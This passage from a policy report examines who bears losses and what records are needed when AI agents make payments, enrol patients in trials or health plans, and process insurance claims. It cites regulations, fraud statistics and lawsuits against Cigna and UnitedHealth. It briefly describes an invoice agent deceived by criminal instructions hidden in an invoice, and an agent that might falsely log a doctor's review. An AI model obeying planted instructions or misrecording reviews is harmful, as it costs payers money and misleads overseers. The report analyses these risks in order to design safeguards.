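| EU's current directive, PSD2 | The payer did not consent | The payer may have consented in advance |
| EU's planned replacement | Fraudsters impersonated a bank or payment firm, among other cases | The fraudster impersonated a supplier |

In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers' accounts but not business accounts, so the business RUSI describes could not rely on it. A consumer whose agent was tricked in the same way would have to show that the transfer was unauthorised. Under the regulation, a transfer does not count as unauthorised if it was made by a person to whom the consumer gave the means of access, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. A bank could argue that connecting an agent to an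 account also gives it the means of access.

The consumer could reply that the fraudster really initiated the transfer. The official commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the means of access through fraud. But here the fraudster never had the consumer's password or card and only influenced software the consumer had chosen. The bank's argument seems stronger, which would leave the consumer with the loss, though a court or regulator could decide otherwise. The bank would have to investigate either way. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) puts the usual deadlines at ten business days for a preliminary finding and 45 days for a final one.

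In the UK, a bank must promptly refund a payment that the payer did not consent to. RUSI points out that a payer can consent in advance, without approving each payment, so the bank can argue that the owner consented when setting up the agent. The owner can answer that permission to pay an invoice does not cover following a criminal's instructions hidden in it. According to RUSI, it is unclear under the rules which argument is right.

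The owner's other option is the UK's refund scheme for authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into making a bank transfer. Sakharova explains in *The PSR's new fraud refund rules* that payment firms using the Faster Payments system must refund victims up to £85,000 within five days. The scheme covers very small businesses. But it applies where the fraudster set out to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and RUSI notes that the rules leave unclear what happens when the target is software.

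RUSI therefore considers it unclear whether these payments qualify for either kind of refund. A bank may refuse one kind because the payment was authorised and the other because a human was not sufficiently involved. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that tests such as "reasonable care" and "gross negligence" assume human behaviour. These tests are hard to apply when an agent pays a fraudulent invoice that its owner never saw. The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests that, without guidance on agents, the existing approach to push payment fraud may indicate by analogy what regulators would do.

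EU law starts from the same idea: under PSD2, the current payment services directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, according to the law firm Ashurst. The planned replacement would make banks responsible for more kinds of fraud. According to the industry blog banking.vision, correct authentication would no longer be enough to protect a bank, and the bank's response to warning signs would also matter. A new account number for an existing supplier could be one of those signs, so this rule might help the owner more than any argument about consent.

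The Bank of England has raised the problem but has not proposed who should pay. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, discussed agents in a speech on 29 June 2026, published as *Agents of change*. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports that she doubted firms could realistically have a person oversee everything their agents do. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports that she also told regulators to address consent, liability and fraud in agents' payments. If she is right about oversight, regulators cannot solve the problem by requiring the owner to confirm every invoice.

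The card networks emphasise evidence. Fourez writes that a clear audit trail will let all parties resolve disputes "quickly and fairly". In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Bring Shoppers, but Merchants Must Close the Sale* (2026), Visa's Pavan HS says that agents raise questions for merchants about fraud controls and service after the purchase. Neither position determines who should bear the loss when an agent is deceived.

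Better evidence could hurt the owner. A complete set of mandates and receipts would prove the bank's argument that the agent had authority to pay up to £1,000 and stayed within it. The same evidence would protect banks against false claims. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that customers could seek refunds by blaming an agent for purchases they had wanted. A signed mandate for the exact order would make that much harder.

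The outcome may therefore depend on how wide a mandate the owner gave. RUSI distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from wider authority to choose recipients. If the owner had approved only listed accounts, the new account would have failed the check. If the bank had paid it anyway, the owner would have a much better case that the payment was unauthorised. A company that sells invoice agents has a reason to encourage wide mandates because they cause fewer interruptions, but they also leave the customer with more of the risk.

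AP2 does not yet make the narrow version easy for bank transfers. Its payee entry has fields for an identifier, a name and a website, but none for an account number. A fraudulent invoice under a real supplier's name could pass the payee check unless someone had linked that supplier's identifier to a verified account. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* advises the companies involved to agree in their contracts who sets and verifies the mandate and when the agent must stop. Otherwise, the AI provider, the payment app and the bank could each have a contract that assigns the loss to someone else.

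## What would have to be on record when an agent enrols patients?

An enrolment is harder to check than a payment. A merchant or bank can check most of a payment from the amount, the payee and the mandate, but an enrolment depends on medical facts and on what the patient understood and agreed to. Enrolment also covers several kinds of transaction, since a patient can join a clinical trial, a health plan, or a care programme, such as a clinic's remote blood-pressure monitoring or a drug manufacturer's scheme to help patients afford its medicine.

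| Enrolment | What an agent could do | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | Search charts for candidates, check entry criteria, send and collect consent forms, submit the enrolment | The patient, the investigator (the doctor responsible for the trial at that site), the sponsor, the ethics board and the medicines regulator |
| Health plan | Look up existing cover, check eligibility for subsidies, record consent, submit the choice of plan | The patient, the insurer and the government agency that pays the subsidy |
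| Care programme | Find patients with a condition, check their insurance, obtain permission to share records, submit the form | The patient, the clinic, and the insurer or manufacturer that pays |

### What the rules for trials and patient data assume

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates electronic trial records under 21 CFR Part 11, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997). The rule requires a secure, time-stamped audit trail of "operator entries and actions" that create, modify or delete a record. Later changes must not hide the original entry. The organisation must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself and let FDA inspectors copy it.

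If an agent changes a patient's status from "unclear" to "eligible", the trail should show the change. But Part 11's audit-trail clause mentions only the date and time of each "operator" action, and Part 11 doesn't define "operator". Other clauses deal with identity by limiting access to authorised individuals. If an agent works through a nurse's account, the trail will look normal and show the nurse as the author of everything the agent did.

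Part 11 is stricter about signatures. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Each signature must belong to one individual whose identity the organisation has verified, and nobody else may use it. An agent therefore cannot sign for itself and may not apply a doctor's stored signature. It can prepare a record for the doctor to sign, but the signature won't show whether the doctor read the chart or just accepted the agent's summary.

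Under FDA's consent rules (21 CFR Part 50), the investigator must explain the trial in language the patient can understand, allow enough time to consider it, and obtain consent before the patient takes part. The patient normally signs and dates a form that the ethics board has approved. An agent could send the form and answer questions, but the investigator would remain responsible. The signed form would not have to show that software gave the explanation.

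The international guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), fits agents better. According to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), its principles and first annex took effect in the EU in July 2025, and a second annex follows on 15 January 2027. The guideline's glossary, reproduced by the Global Health Training Centre, defines an audit trail as including both "manual or automated" actions, so an agent's actions belong in it. *Final ICH E6(R3) Guideline on GCP released* adds that systems should preserve the first entry and any later change, with a reason where appropriate, and that audit trail reviews should be planned and based on risk. FDA (2025) has adopted E6(R3) as guidance, which is not legally binding (Bieze, 2025, *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)*).

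Hospitals and insurers in the US also have to follow the security rules of HIPAA, the federal law on health information. One rule, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic patient data, but doesn't list what each entry must contain. Neighbouring clauses in eCFR's *Technical safeguards* limit access to "persons or software programs" with access rights and require a unique name or number for each user. A hospital can therefore give an agent its own identity and log every chart the agent opens. The log won't show what happens after the data leaves the hospital, which matters for manufacturers' care programmes because HIPAA generally doesn't cover the manufacturer.

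None of these rules specifically requires a record of who gave the agent its task. But trial sites keep a log of the staff to whom the investigator has delegated work, and they could add the agent to it, along with its software version, the tasks it may perform and the person who supervises it. The audit trail would then need to record the agent's actions under its own identifier instead of a staff member's account.

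### How brokers enrolled people without their consent

The best evidence of what can go wrong with enrolment at scale comes from the US health insurance marketplaces, where people buy subsidised plans. Human salespeople caused the problems there. US law calls them "agents and brokers", but "brokers" alone avoids confusion with AI agents. Insurers pay them a commission for each person they enrol.

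*Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), describes how easily brokers could misuse the federal marketplace, which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs. Any registered broker could open a person's enrolment record by entering a name and date of birth and declaring that the person had consented. Some brokers then enrolled people in new plans or switched their existing ones. Victims might find out only when they saw a doctor or when the tax authority asked about their subsidy. GAO found at least 160,000 applications for 2024 with changes that were probably unauthorised.

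According to a companion GAO report, CMS confirmed 66,548 complaints about unauthorised enrolments and plan switches in 2023 and 299,604 in 2025.

CMS had rules on consent throughout this period. Brokers must document consent before they search for a person, submit an application or choose a plan. BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina's *New Requirements for Obtaining Consent Prior To Assisting Consumers* lists what the document has to contain:

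- the scope, purpose and duration of the consent
- the date
- the names of the consumer and of the broker or agency
- a way to withdraw consent.

Brokers must also document that the consumer reviewed the application. They must keep both records for ten years and produce them on request. Under CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), a broker can document having explained the application's legal declarations by including a stock sentence: "The attestations at the end of the application were explained to me."

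These records did little to stop abuse because the brokers controlled them. CMS did not verify consent before a broker acted, and it did not routinely review the documents afterwards. People in the industry told GAO that brokers often only declared that they had consent, for example by ticking a box, and that the documents were easy to forge. The enrolment platform HealthSherpa lets brokers delete consent documentation. Such records come from the party whose conduct is in question, as does a confirmation logged by an AI agent's own interface.

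### What changed in the marketplace

CMS received 73,884 complaints about unauthorised plan switches in the first half of 2024 (CMS, 2024). That July, it began blocking brokers from changing the enrolment of anyone they weren't already associated with, unless the consumer joined a three-way call with the marketplace's call centre. Confirmed complaints about switches fell from 87,544 in 2024 to 29,083 in 2025.

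Confirmed complaints about new enrolments rose from 48,787 in 2023 to 270,521 in 2025. From October 2024, CMS blocked brokers' new applications that lacked a verifiable Social Security number or immigration document, but a broker could still submit an application with a stolen number. Some complaints concern enrolments from the year before, so the figures are an imperfect test of either block, but they suggest that the block on switches worked better than the paperwork had.

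The call centre identified consumers on these calls by details such as name, address and date of birth, and CMS officials told GAO that people had impersonated consumers.

CMS has since designed a stronger check, described in its *EDE Change Request (CR) 109* (2026), and enrolment platforms must introduce it by 12 October 2026. The platform sends the consumer a single-use code or link that expires within 15 minutes, and the broker cannot proceed until the consumer responds. The platform must also verify the consumer's identity if the application is new, the broker is new to the consumer, or an existing plan costs the consumer $30 a month or less. CMS is retiring the July 2024 block and the three-way calls at the same time.

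A code works only if it reaches the right person. GAO found the same phone number or email address on many consumers' applications, and some of these contact details appeared to belong to brokers. CMS prohibits this, and the identity check should catch many cases. Protection is weakest for an existing client with a more expensive plan whose contact details the broker has already replaced.

The code also authorises a broker without approving any particular plan. According to HealthSherpa, the authorisation is linked to the broker's marketplace username and is needed once per plan year on each platform. A broker who has it could pick a plan the consumer never saw, so the separate consent and review documents still matter. CMS's *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2027 Final Rule* (2026) requires brokers to use a standard federal form for both documents from plan year 2028.

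California, Georgia and New Mexico run their own marketplaces and already use one-time codes. Officials in two of these states told GAO that unauthorised enrolments were not a significant problem there. The codes may be the reason, although the states could differ from the federal marketplace in other ways.

### What carries over to AI agents

The company that deploys an AI agent may earn commission, even though the agent does not. If the company also writes and stores the consent records, an insurer or regulator has no better evidence than CMS had. A system outside the agent's control should therefore send the code to contact details the agent cannot change. The record should link the consumer's approval to one plan, its price and the income figure on the application.

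Agents would also make it harder to notice abuse from volume alone. CMS suspected brokers of sharing logins when one account submitted more than 800 enrolments in a day, but that volume might be normal for an AI agent. In March 2024, CMS began requiring brokers to log in again every 12 hours instead of every 30 days, and the number of sessions fell sharply. If an agent used a broker's login, CMS could not tell whether the broker, a colleague or the software had submitted an application. Even the licence number on an application may be the agency's rather than the broker's.

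Taking away permission can be slow as well. CMS (2024) suspended 850 brokers on suspicion of fraud or abuse, but GAO reports that CMS later reinstated them to better follow its legal procedures. A regulator that wanted to stop a company's agent might likewise have to give the company notice and a chance to respond. A platform can act faster if its contract lets it suspend the agent's credentials while someone investigates.

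### What screening agents have achieved so far

There is little evidence on agents that enrol patients autonomously. Recent trial studies mostly test *prescreening*, a search of existing charts for people who might qualify. Those people still have to consent and go through examinations and laboratory tests before they can enrol.

*TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026) tested a system for early cancer trials. A language model extracts seven facts from a patient's notes, and fixed rules classify the patient as eligible, not eligible or ambiguous. If a fact is missing, the system emails the investigator, reads the reply and classifies the patient again. The system classified all 90 test cases correctly, taking about 2.3 minutes per 30 cases. Five human reviewers averaged 96.7% accuracy on 30 of the cases and took 9.8 minutes.

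This is weak evidence about real patients, because language models invented the cases using the same seven criteria that the rules apply. The perfect score also followed a correction. The rules initially recognised "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer", so the first results disagreed with the answer key in more than half of the cases one model wrote. The investigator still makes every final decision. The version Kern used kept its logs for at most seven days, while early cancer trials typically last two to three years.

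*AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* compared three language models with human reviewers on 85 patients and 341 possible patient-trial matches. The models found between 83.3% and 92.2% of the matches that reviewers considered eligible. They disagreed with the reviewers more often on longer criteria. All three are well behind today's best models.

Sensitivity is also the wrong measure for deciding whether an agent may enrol patients unaided. It doesn't count ineligible patients whom the model accepts, so a model that accepted everyone would score 100%. To protect patients, the sponsor would need to know how many accepted patients should have been excluded.

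Other systems help doctors find trials. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that one of them, TrialGPT, found over 90% of relevant trials while narrowing the search to under 6% of the collection. But good matching does not guarantee more enrolments. Kern cites a randomised study of 20,707 patients in which an accurate screening model had no effect on enrolment, largely because 23.2% of its notifications were rejected for lack of key clinical facts.

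CMS has no plans for automatic enrolment in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. *CMS: No plans to eliminate Medicare brokers* (Rupe, 2026) reports a letter in which the agency said it does not use AI bots to enrol people in private Medicare plans or drug plans. It may use AI to answer questions and help people compare plans. Nobody seems to have published error rates for agents that enrol patients in care programmes.

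### One trial enrolment

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to recruit for an early cancer trial that tests a new drug's safety and dose. As in Kern's test, patients may join only if their bilirubin, a measure of liver function, is at most 1.2 mg/dL.

1. On Monday, the agent finds a patient whose last bilirubin result was 1.1. The investigator agrees to contact her.
2. On Tuesday, the ethics board replaces version 4 of the consent form with version 5, which adds a newly discovered risk to the liver.
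3. On Wednesday, the agent sends the patient a saved copy of version 4. A nurse discusses it with her and she signs.
4. On Thursday, a new blood test shows a bilirubin level of 1.4.
5. On Friday, the agent submits the enrolment, using the old result of 1.1.

The agent's log could be accurate in every detail and still make this enrolment look correct, because it would contain a genuine signature and a genuine result under the limit. People who rely on the enrolment also need records from other systems.

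| Who is checking | What they want to know | Records they need |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Did the patient meet every criterion when she enrolled? | The protocol version; the value, date and source for each criterion; the laboratory's own results; the investigator's signed decision on eligibility |
| Ethics board | Did she agree to the trial it had approved? | The approved form and its date; the version she signed; the messages the agent sent her; who answered her questions; any later withdrawal |
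| Inspector | Can the whole history be reconstructed and trusted? | All of these records; the full audit trail, including corrections; the agent's identity, version and permissions; who gave it the task; evidence that the system had been tested |

The laboratory's record shows that the patient was ineligible, and the ethics board's approval shows that she signed an outdated form. A gate could have blocked the enrolment for either reason, but only if it got the latest result and the current form number directly from the hospital's systems rather than from the agent. It should also require the investigator to sign the eligibility decision after seeing Thursday's result.

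The ethics board would have a harder job if the agent also answered patients' questions. It can approve a leaflet word for word, but an agent may explain the same risk differently to each patient. The board would need to approve rules for what the agent may discuss and when it must bring in a person, then read a sample of the transcripts.

### Why a signature does not prove understanding

Suppose another patient meets every criterion and signs version 5. She may understand that the trial is testing safety and dose and that the drug may not help her, or she may believe that her doctor has chosen a proven treatment. The signature, time and form would be identical in both cases. By the same reasoning that Zhao applied to emails, an auditor who has only these records cannot conclude that she understood.

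To check whether a patient understands the trial, the hospital could ask her to explain in her own words what it is for, what its main risks are and whether she can leave. If she answers that the drug will cure her, the hospital has a clear reason to stop and explain again. Her answers would be more useful to record than how long she had the consent form open, since she might have left it on the screen while making lunch.

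A patient's good answers suggest that she understands the trial, but they don't prove it. She might repeat phrases from the form without understanding them, or forget a risk before the first dose. The evidence is weaker if the agent that explained the trial also grades her answers, because it could make the same mistake twice. A member of staff who knows the trial should talk to her and record whether they think she understands it before the gate lets the agent submit the enrolment.

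## What would have to be on record when an agent handles insurance claims?

Many health insurers promise that a doctor will decide whether a treatment was medically necessary, and some laws require it. The doctor's signature shows who took responsibility for the decision, but a doctor can sign without opening the patient's file.

A claim usually goes through six steps, and an agent could do some of the work in each.

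| Step | What an agent could do | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Read the form and bills, open a file, ask for missing documents | Every document as it arrived, with its date and sender |
| Coverage check | Confirm that the policy was in force and covers this loss or treatment | The version of the policy and the clause that applies |
| Assessment | Compare medical notes or damage reports with the insurer's criteria | The documents used, the version of the criteria, any conflicting evidence |
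| Decision | Approve, reduce or deny the claim, or recommend one of these | The outcome and its ground, who decided, what they looked at |
| Payment | Instruct the bank | The payee, the amount, the grant, the bank's response |
| Appeal | Assemble the file for a new reviewer | New evidence, the new reviewer's name, the reason for upholding or reversing |

### Why approving and denying need separate permissions

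An agent that wrongly approves a claim costs someone money. Often the insurer bears the loss, but many large American employers pay their staff's medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (Emerson, 2026) reports a lawsuit in which such employers accuse UnitedHealth of approving claims improperly. A wrong approval at least leaves a payment in a bank's ledger, where an auditor can find it and the payer can try to recover the money.

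When an insurer wrongly denies a claim, the patient pays the bill or goes without the treatment. Because there is no payment to review, the insurer may never learn of its mistake unless someone appeals, and few people do. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, private Medicare plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals.

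A low number of successful appeals is a poor reason to give an agent more freedom. If an agent wrongly denies 1,000 claims and 5% of the patients appeal, the other 950 denials will look correct in its history. An insurer would learn more by having doctors review a random sample of denials, including ones that nobody challenged.

An insurer could reasonably let an agent approve small claims on its own but only recommend denials. A reduced payment should count as a denial of the unpaid amount. Otherwise, the agent could offer $1 on a $1,000 claim and record it as an approval.

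### What examiners already expect in a claim file

States regulate most insurance in the United States. Their regulators belong to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which writes model rules that each state can adopt or change. The NAIC's *Unfair Property/Casualty Claims Settlement Practices Model Regulation* (1997) requires each claim file to contain enough detail for an examiner to reconstruct what the insurer did. The file must also show when the insurer received, processed or mailed each relevant document.

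NAIC's definitions are broad enough to cover an AI agent's work. Documentation includes "all pertinent communications, transactions, notes, work papers", and investigation includes everything an insurer does to determine what it owes. The regulation uses the word "agent" only for a person or legal entity that represents the insurer. An AI agent is neither, so the insurer cannot treat it as an outside representative and has to document the AI agent's work as its own.

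The regulation predates AI agents by decades, so it is less clear how much detail this requires. If an agent compares photographs of a damaged roof with a builder's estimate, the file should probably identify the photographs, the estimate, the agent's version and its conclusion. Without them, an examiner could see that the insurer paid half the estimate but could not work out why.

Examiners also look for patterns. The *Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Model Regulation*, as published by the Kansas Department of Insurance, treats violations as an unfair practice if they are frequent enough "to indicate a general business practice". A tired claims handler may misread an exclusion once, but an agent may repeat the mistake in every similar claim and reach that threshold in a day. Examiners therefore need to be able to search files by agent version and by the clause the agent applied. They may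 also want more than claim files, because NAIC's *Market Conduct Record Retention and Production Model Regulation* (2004) covers complaints and declined applications as well.

In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin on AI, and about half the states have since issued a version of it. The bulletin says that existing laws, including those on unfair claims practices, apply to decisions that AI makes or supports. It also says that each insurer should keep a written programme for governing its AI systems, and that examiners may ask for documents about particular systems, including ones bought from vendors.

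NAIC has since developed a questionnaire, the *AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, to help examiners decide what to ask for. A draft has four optional parts, covering how much an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, the details of its high-risk systems, and the data behind its models. Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues report in *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* that the pilot was to run from March to September 2026. NAIC now calls the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, and Monitaur reports in *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month* (2026) that it is due to be revised in September and October.

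Unlike the older regulation, the questionnaire covers systems rather than individual claims. An insurer could describe its claims agent fully and accurately in all four parts of the questionnaire and still be unable to show why the agent recommended denying one patient's scan.

### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

The best-known example of reviewers signing decisions apparently without examining them involves software much simpler than an AI agent. The health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna will cover the test or treatment. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that when it wasn't, Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

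According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months.

The same doctor denied a claim from Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician, for a $350 vitamin D test. The denial letter called the test medically unnecessary, although the test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

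The record of a batch denial like this can pass most checks. The invented entries below describe two denials, one by a doctor who reviewed the claim and one by a doctor who did not.

| Field | Reviewed claim | Unreviewed claim |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | A named, licensed doctor | A named, licensed doctor |
| Reason | Not medically necessary | Not medically necessary |
| Criteria | Current version | Current version |
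| Signature | Valid | Valid |
| Material opened | Doctor's notes and test results | None |
| Time from opening to signing | 6 minutes | No file opened |
| Claims signed at once | 1 | 50 |

The first four fields identify the doctor responsible and the rule applied. An examiner who had only those fields would see two denials that looked identical and properly authorised, and would need the last three fields to discover the missing review.

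Of the three, the record of what material the reviewer opened is the most useful. As with a consent form, a long time on the screen proves little, but a very short time is strong evidence that no real review took place. Average times can also mislead, because a few long reviews can hide many shorter ones. If Cigna's doctors had spent a minute on one claim in a hundred, they would have had about 0.6 seconds for each of the others.

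The list of opened documents should come from the system that stores them, because an agent that prepares denials could also record that the doctor had read the notes even if the doctor had not. HIPAA's logging rule covers health insurers, so many of them should already have such a log. The log must distinguish the doctor's user account from the agent's, or the agent's reading will look like a medical review.

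Cigna (2023) disputes the story. It describes PxDx as code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and says the review takes place after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* (Becker's Payer Issues) also reports Cigna's reply that a physician individually reviews each claim with a mismatch and receives no more than 50 at a time. The Cigna Group, the parent company, adds in a fact sheet that PxDx automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that patients treated within Cigna's network should not receive a bill after a denial.

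Most of this is compatible with the report. If 300,000 denials were the remaining 6%, PxDx would have checked about five million claims in those two months. The main disagreement is over what the doctors did with the mismatches. A log of the files each doctor opened could show which account is right.

### What the Cigna lawsuit has decided so far

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Some of their plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that PxDx met this requirement because Cigna's doctors used the system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the plans' wording did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

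The judge had to assume for this ruling that the patients' account was true, so it does not establish that Cigna's doctors acted this way. In its later answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary, but again denied that the system was an "algorithm".

The court relied on Cigna's own records to decide which patients could sue over its use of PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the provider, and that none existed for three of the patients. Those patients had no evidence to the contrary, so the court found that PxDx had not reviewed their claims and that they could not sue over it.

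That conclusion depends on Cigna having sent a letter every time. As in Zhao's email case, a missing entry proves something only if the record is otherwise complete. An insurer that uses agents could avoid the problem by recording for every decision whether software took part, even when it didn't.

The case has not reached trial. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under the timetable both sides proposed in August, the patients would ask the court by 29 October 2026 to let them represent a wider class, and Cigna would respond by 11 January 2027.

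### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In a second case, staff may have felt bound to follow a prediction. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for the rehabilitation of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man with a broken leg and ankle, after about 19 days. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. His estate and other patients are suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, which Potter describes as a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database.

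The patients say UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement. Its subsidiary Optum says the tool guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The surviving claims are about breach of contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the court must decide whether the company kept that promise.

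In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), ordered UnitedHealth to hand over much more than the lead patients' files, including:

- its policies and staff training for these claims since 2017
- documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions
- its internal AI review board's oversight of the tool
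- pay, performance and disciplinary records for the staff who recommend how much care to cover
- documents from government investigations into its use of AI for these claims.

The company does not have to produce the tool's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, because the court was not persuaded that they bear on the contract claims. The court considered the staff's instructions and incentives more relevant than the code to finding out who really decided.

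The staff records could matter a great deal, because a claim file might contain a doctor's signature and a sound medical reason without mentioning the pressure staff were under. Potter reports that internal documents gave a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, although the target may have applied to an average across patients. If an insurer gives reviewers a target for how often to accept an agent's recommendations, an examiner needs to see that target too.

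The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Many accounts of the case report the 90% as nH Predict's error rate. Out of 10,000 denials, however, patients would have appealed 20 and won 18, and nobody would have ruled on the other 9,980. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower. It could still be high, and UnitedHealth would need an independent review of unchallenged denials to show otherwise.

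The court also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after the insurer began using the tool and the company behind it. The increase is a reason to investigate, but other policies may have changed at the same time.

No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care. Elkins (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the patients to ask to represent a wider class, and a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). UnitedHealth has also raised a new defence, that courts may not second-guess prices filed with a regulator, and the patients argue in the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that it did so too late.

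### Laws that keep some denials for people

California has long barred anyone except a competent, licensed health professional from denying care as medically unnecessary. A state law, SB 1120, has applied this rule explicitly to AI since January 2025. A licensed professional, not an algorithm, must decide whether to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. The insurer must also let regulators inspect its software.

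Other states have similar laws. Arizona requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgement, and Texas prohibits automated systems from making these denials even in part. For private Medicare plans, federal rules require a doctor or other suitable health professional to review a denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it.

Traditional Medicare is testing a related arrangement. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) announced a six-year trial, called WISeR, in which private companies use technology to review requests for selected services that CMS considers vulnerable to waste or fraud. The trial began in six states in January 2026. CMS says providers can ask for approval before treatment or have the company review the claim after treatment but before Medicare pays.

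The companies have a financial reason to refuse requests, because they earn a share of the savings from their reviews. CMS therefore requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal and can withhold payment from a company, or remove it from the trial, if its decisions are inaccurate. According to a question-and-answer sheet from Warren County, NJ, providers with a good record of compliance may later receive a "gold card" exempting them from full review. WISeR has no equivalent reward for software with a good record.

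Laws like these cap an agent's autonomy however good its records are. Even if doctors confirmed 10,000 of its recommended denials in a row, the agent still could not issue the next one itself. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it could reach level 5 for approvals, with people only observing, but no higher than level 4 for these denials. For them, the record only has to show that a qualified person really made the decision. An insurer with too few reviewers may formally comply with the law and still produce the same hurried signatures.

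The cap generally covers only medical necessity, so an agent might still deny a claim because the policy had lapsed or a code was missing. One of the patients suing Cigna said the company had denied her claim because the procedure code was "missing or invalid". An insurer could avoid a medical review by labelling a medical dispute as a paperwork problem, so examiners should check the reason given for each denial against the documents. State laws also generally do not reach employers that pay medical claims themselves, and these medical rules do not apply to claims for a burst pipe or a damaged car.

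### One denied claim

Suppose a woman in California has health insurance through her employer. She has a stroke, and her hospital asks the insurer to cover a month of inpatient rehabilitation, which costs $60,000. The insurer's criteria require her to be able to manage three hours of therapy a day.

1. On Monday, the insurer's agent confirms that her policy covers rehabilitation. It finds a note saying that she managed only one hour of therapy and recommends a denial.
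2. On Tuesday, the hospital sends a new note. She has now managed three hours. The agent files the note but does not change its recommendation.
3. On Wednesday at 14:02, a doctor signs the denial along with 39 others, without opening her file.
4. On Thursday, the agent sends out the denial letters.

The insurer has already paid $230,000 for her care this year. It has bought cover from a *reinsurer*, a company that insures insurers, for the part of any patient's claims above $250,000 in a year. If the insurer approved the stay, her total would reach $290,000 and the reinsurer would owe $40,000. After the denial, the reinsurer owes nothing, but it could owe the $40,000 months later if an appeal succeeds.

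| Who is checking | What they want to know | Records they need |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Why did the insurer refuse, and how can she challenge it? | The specific reason, the plan term and criteria behind it, instructions for appealing, and copies of the relevant documents if she asks |
| Hospital | Did the insurer consider the latest evidence? | The clinical reason, the documents received and their dates, and the name and phone number of the professional responsible |
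| Reinsurer | Might it still have to pay, and did the insurer handle the claim properly? | The total paid so far, the disputed amount, the status of any appeal, the policy terms and the evidence for the decision |
| Examiner | Did a qualified person decide, and has the same thing happened to others? | The whole claim file, the agent's version and recommendation, the log of documents the doctor opened, the other 39 denials, and any targets for reviewers |

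Federal rules for employer health plans entitle the patient to most of the records in her row, and California requires the insurer to give the hospital the responsible professional's name and phone number. The reinsurer's rights usually come from its contract, which may require early notice of expensive claims and allow it to inspect the files. The reinsurer can check the $40,000 without seeing every detail of the patient's medical history.

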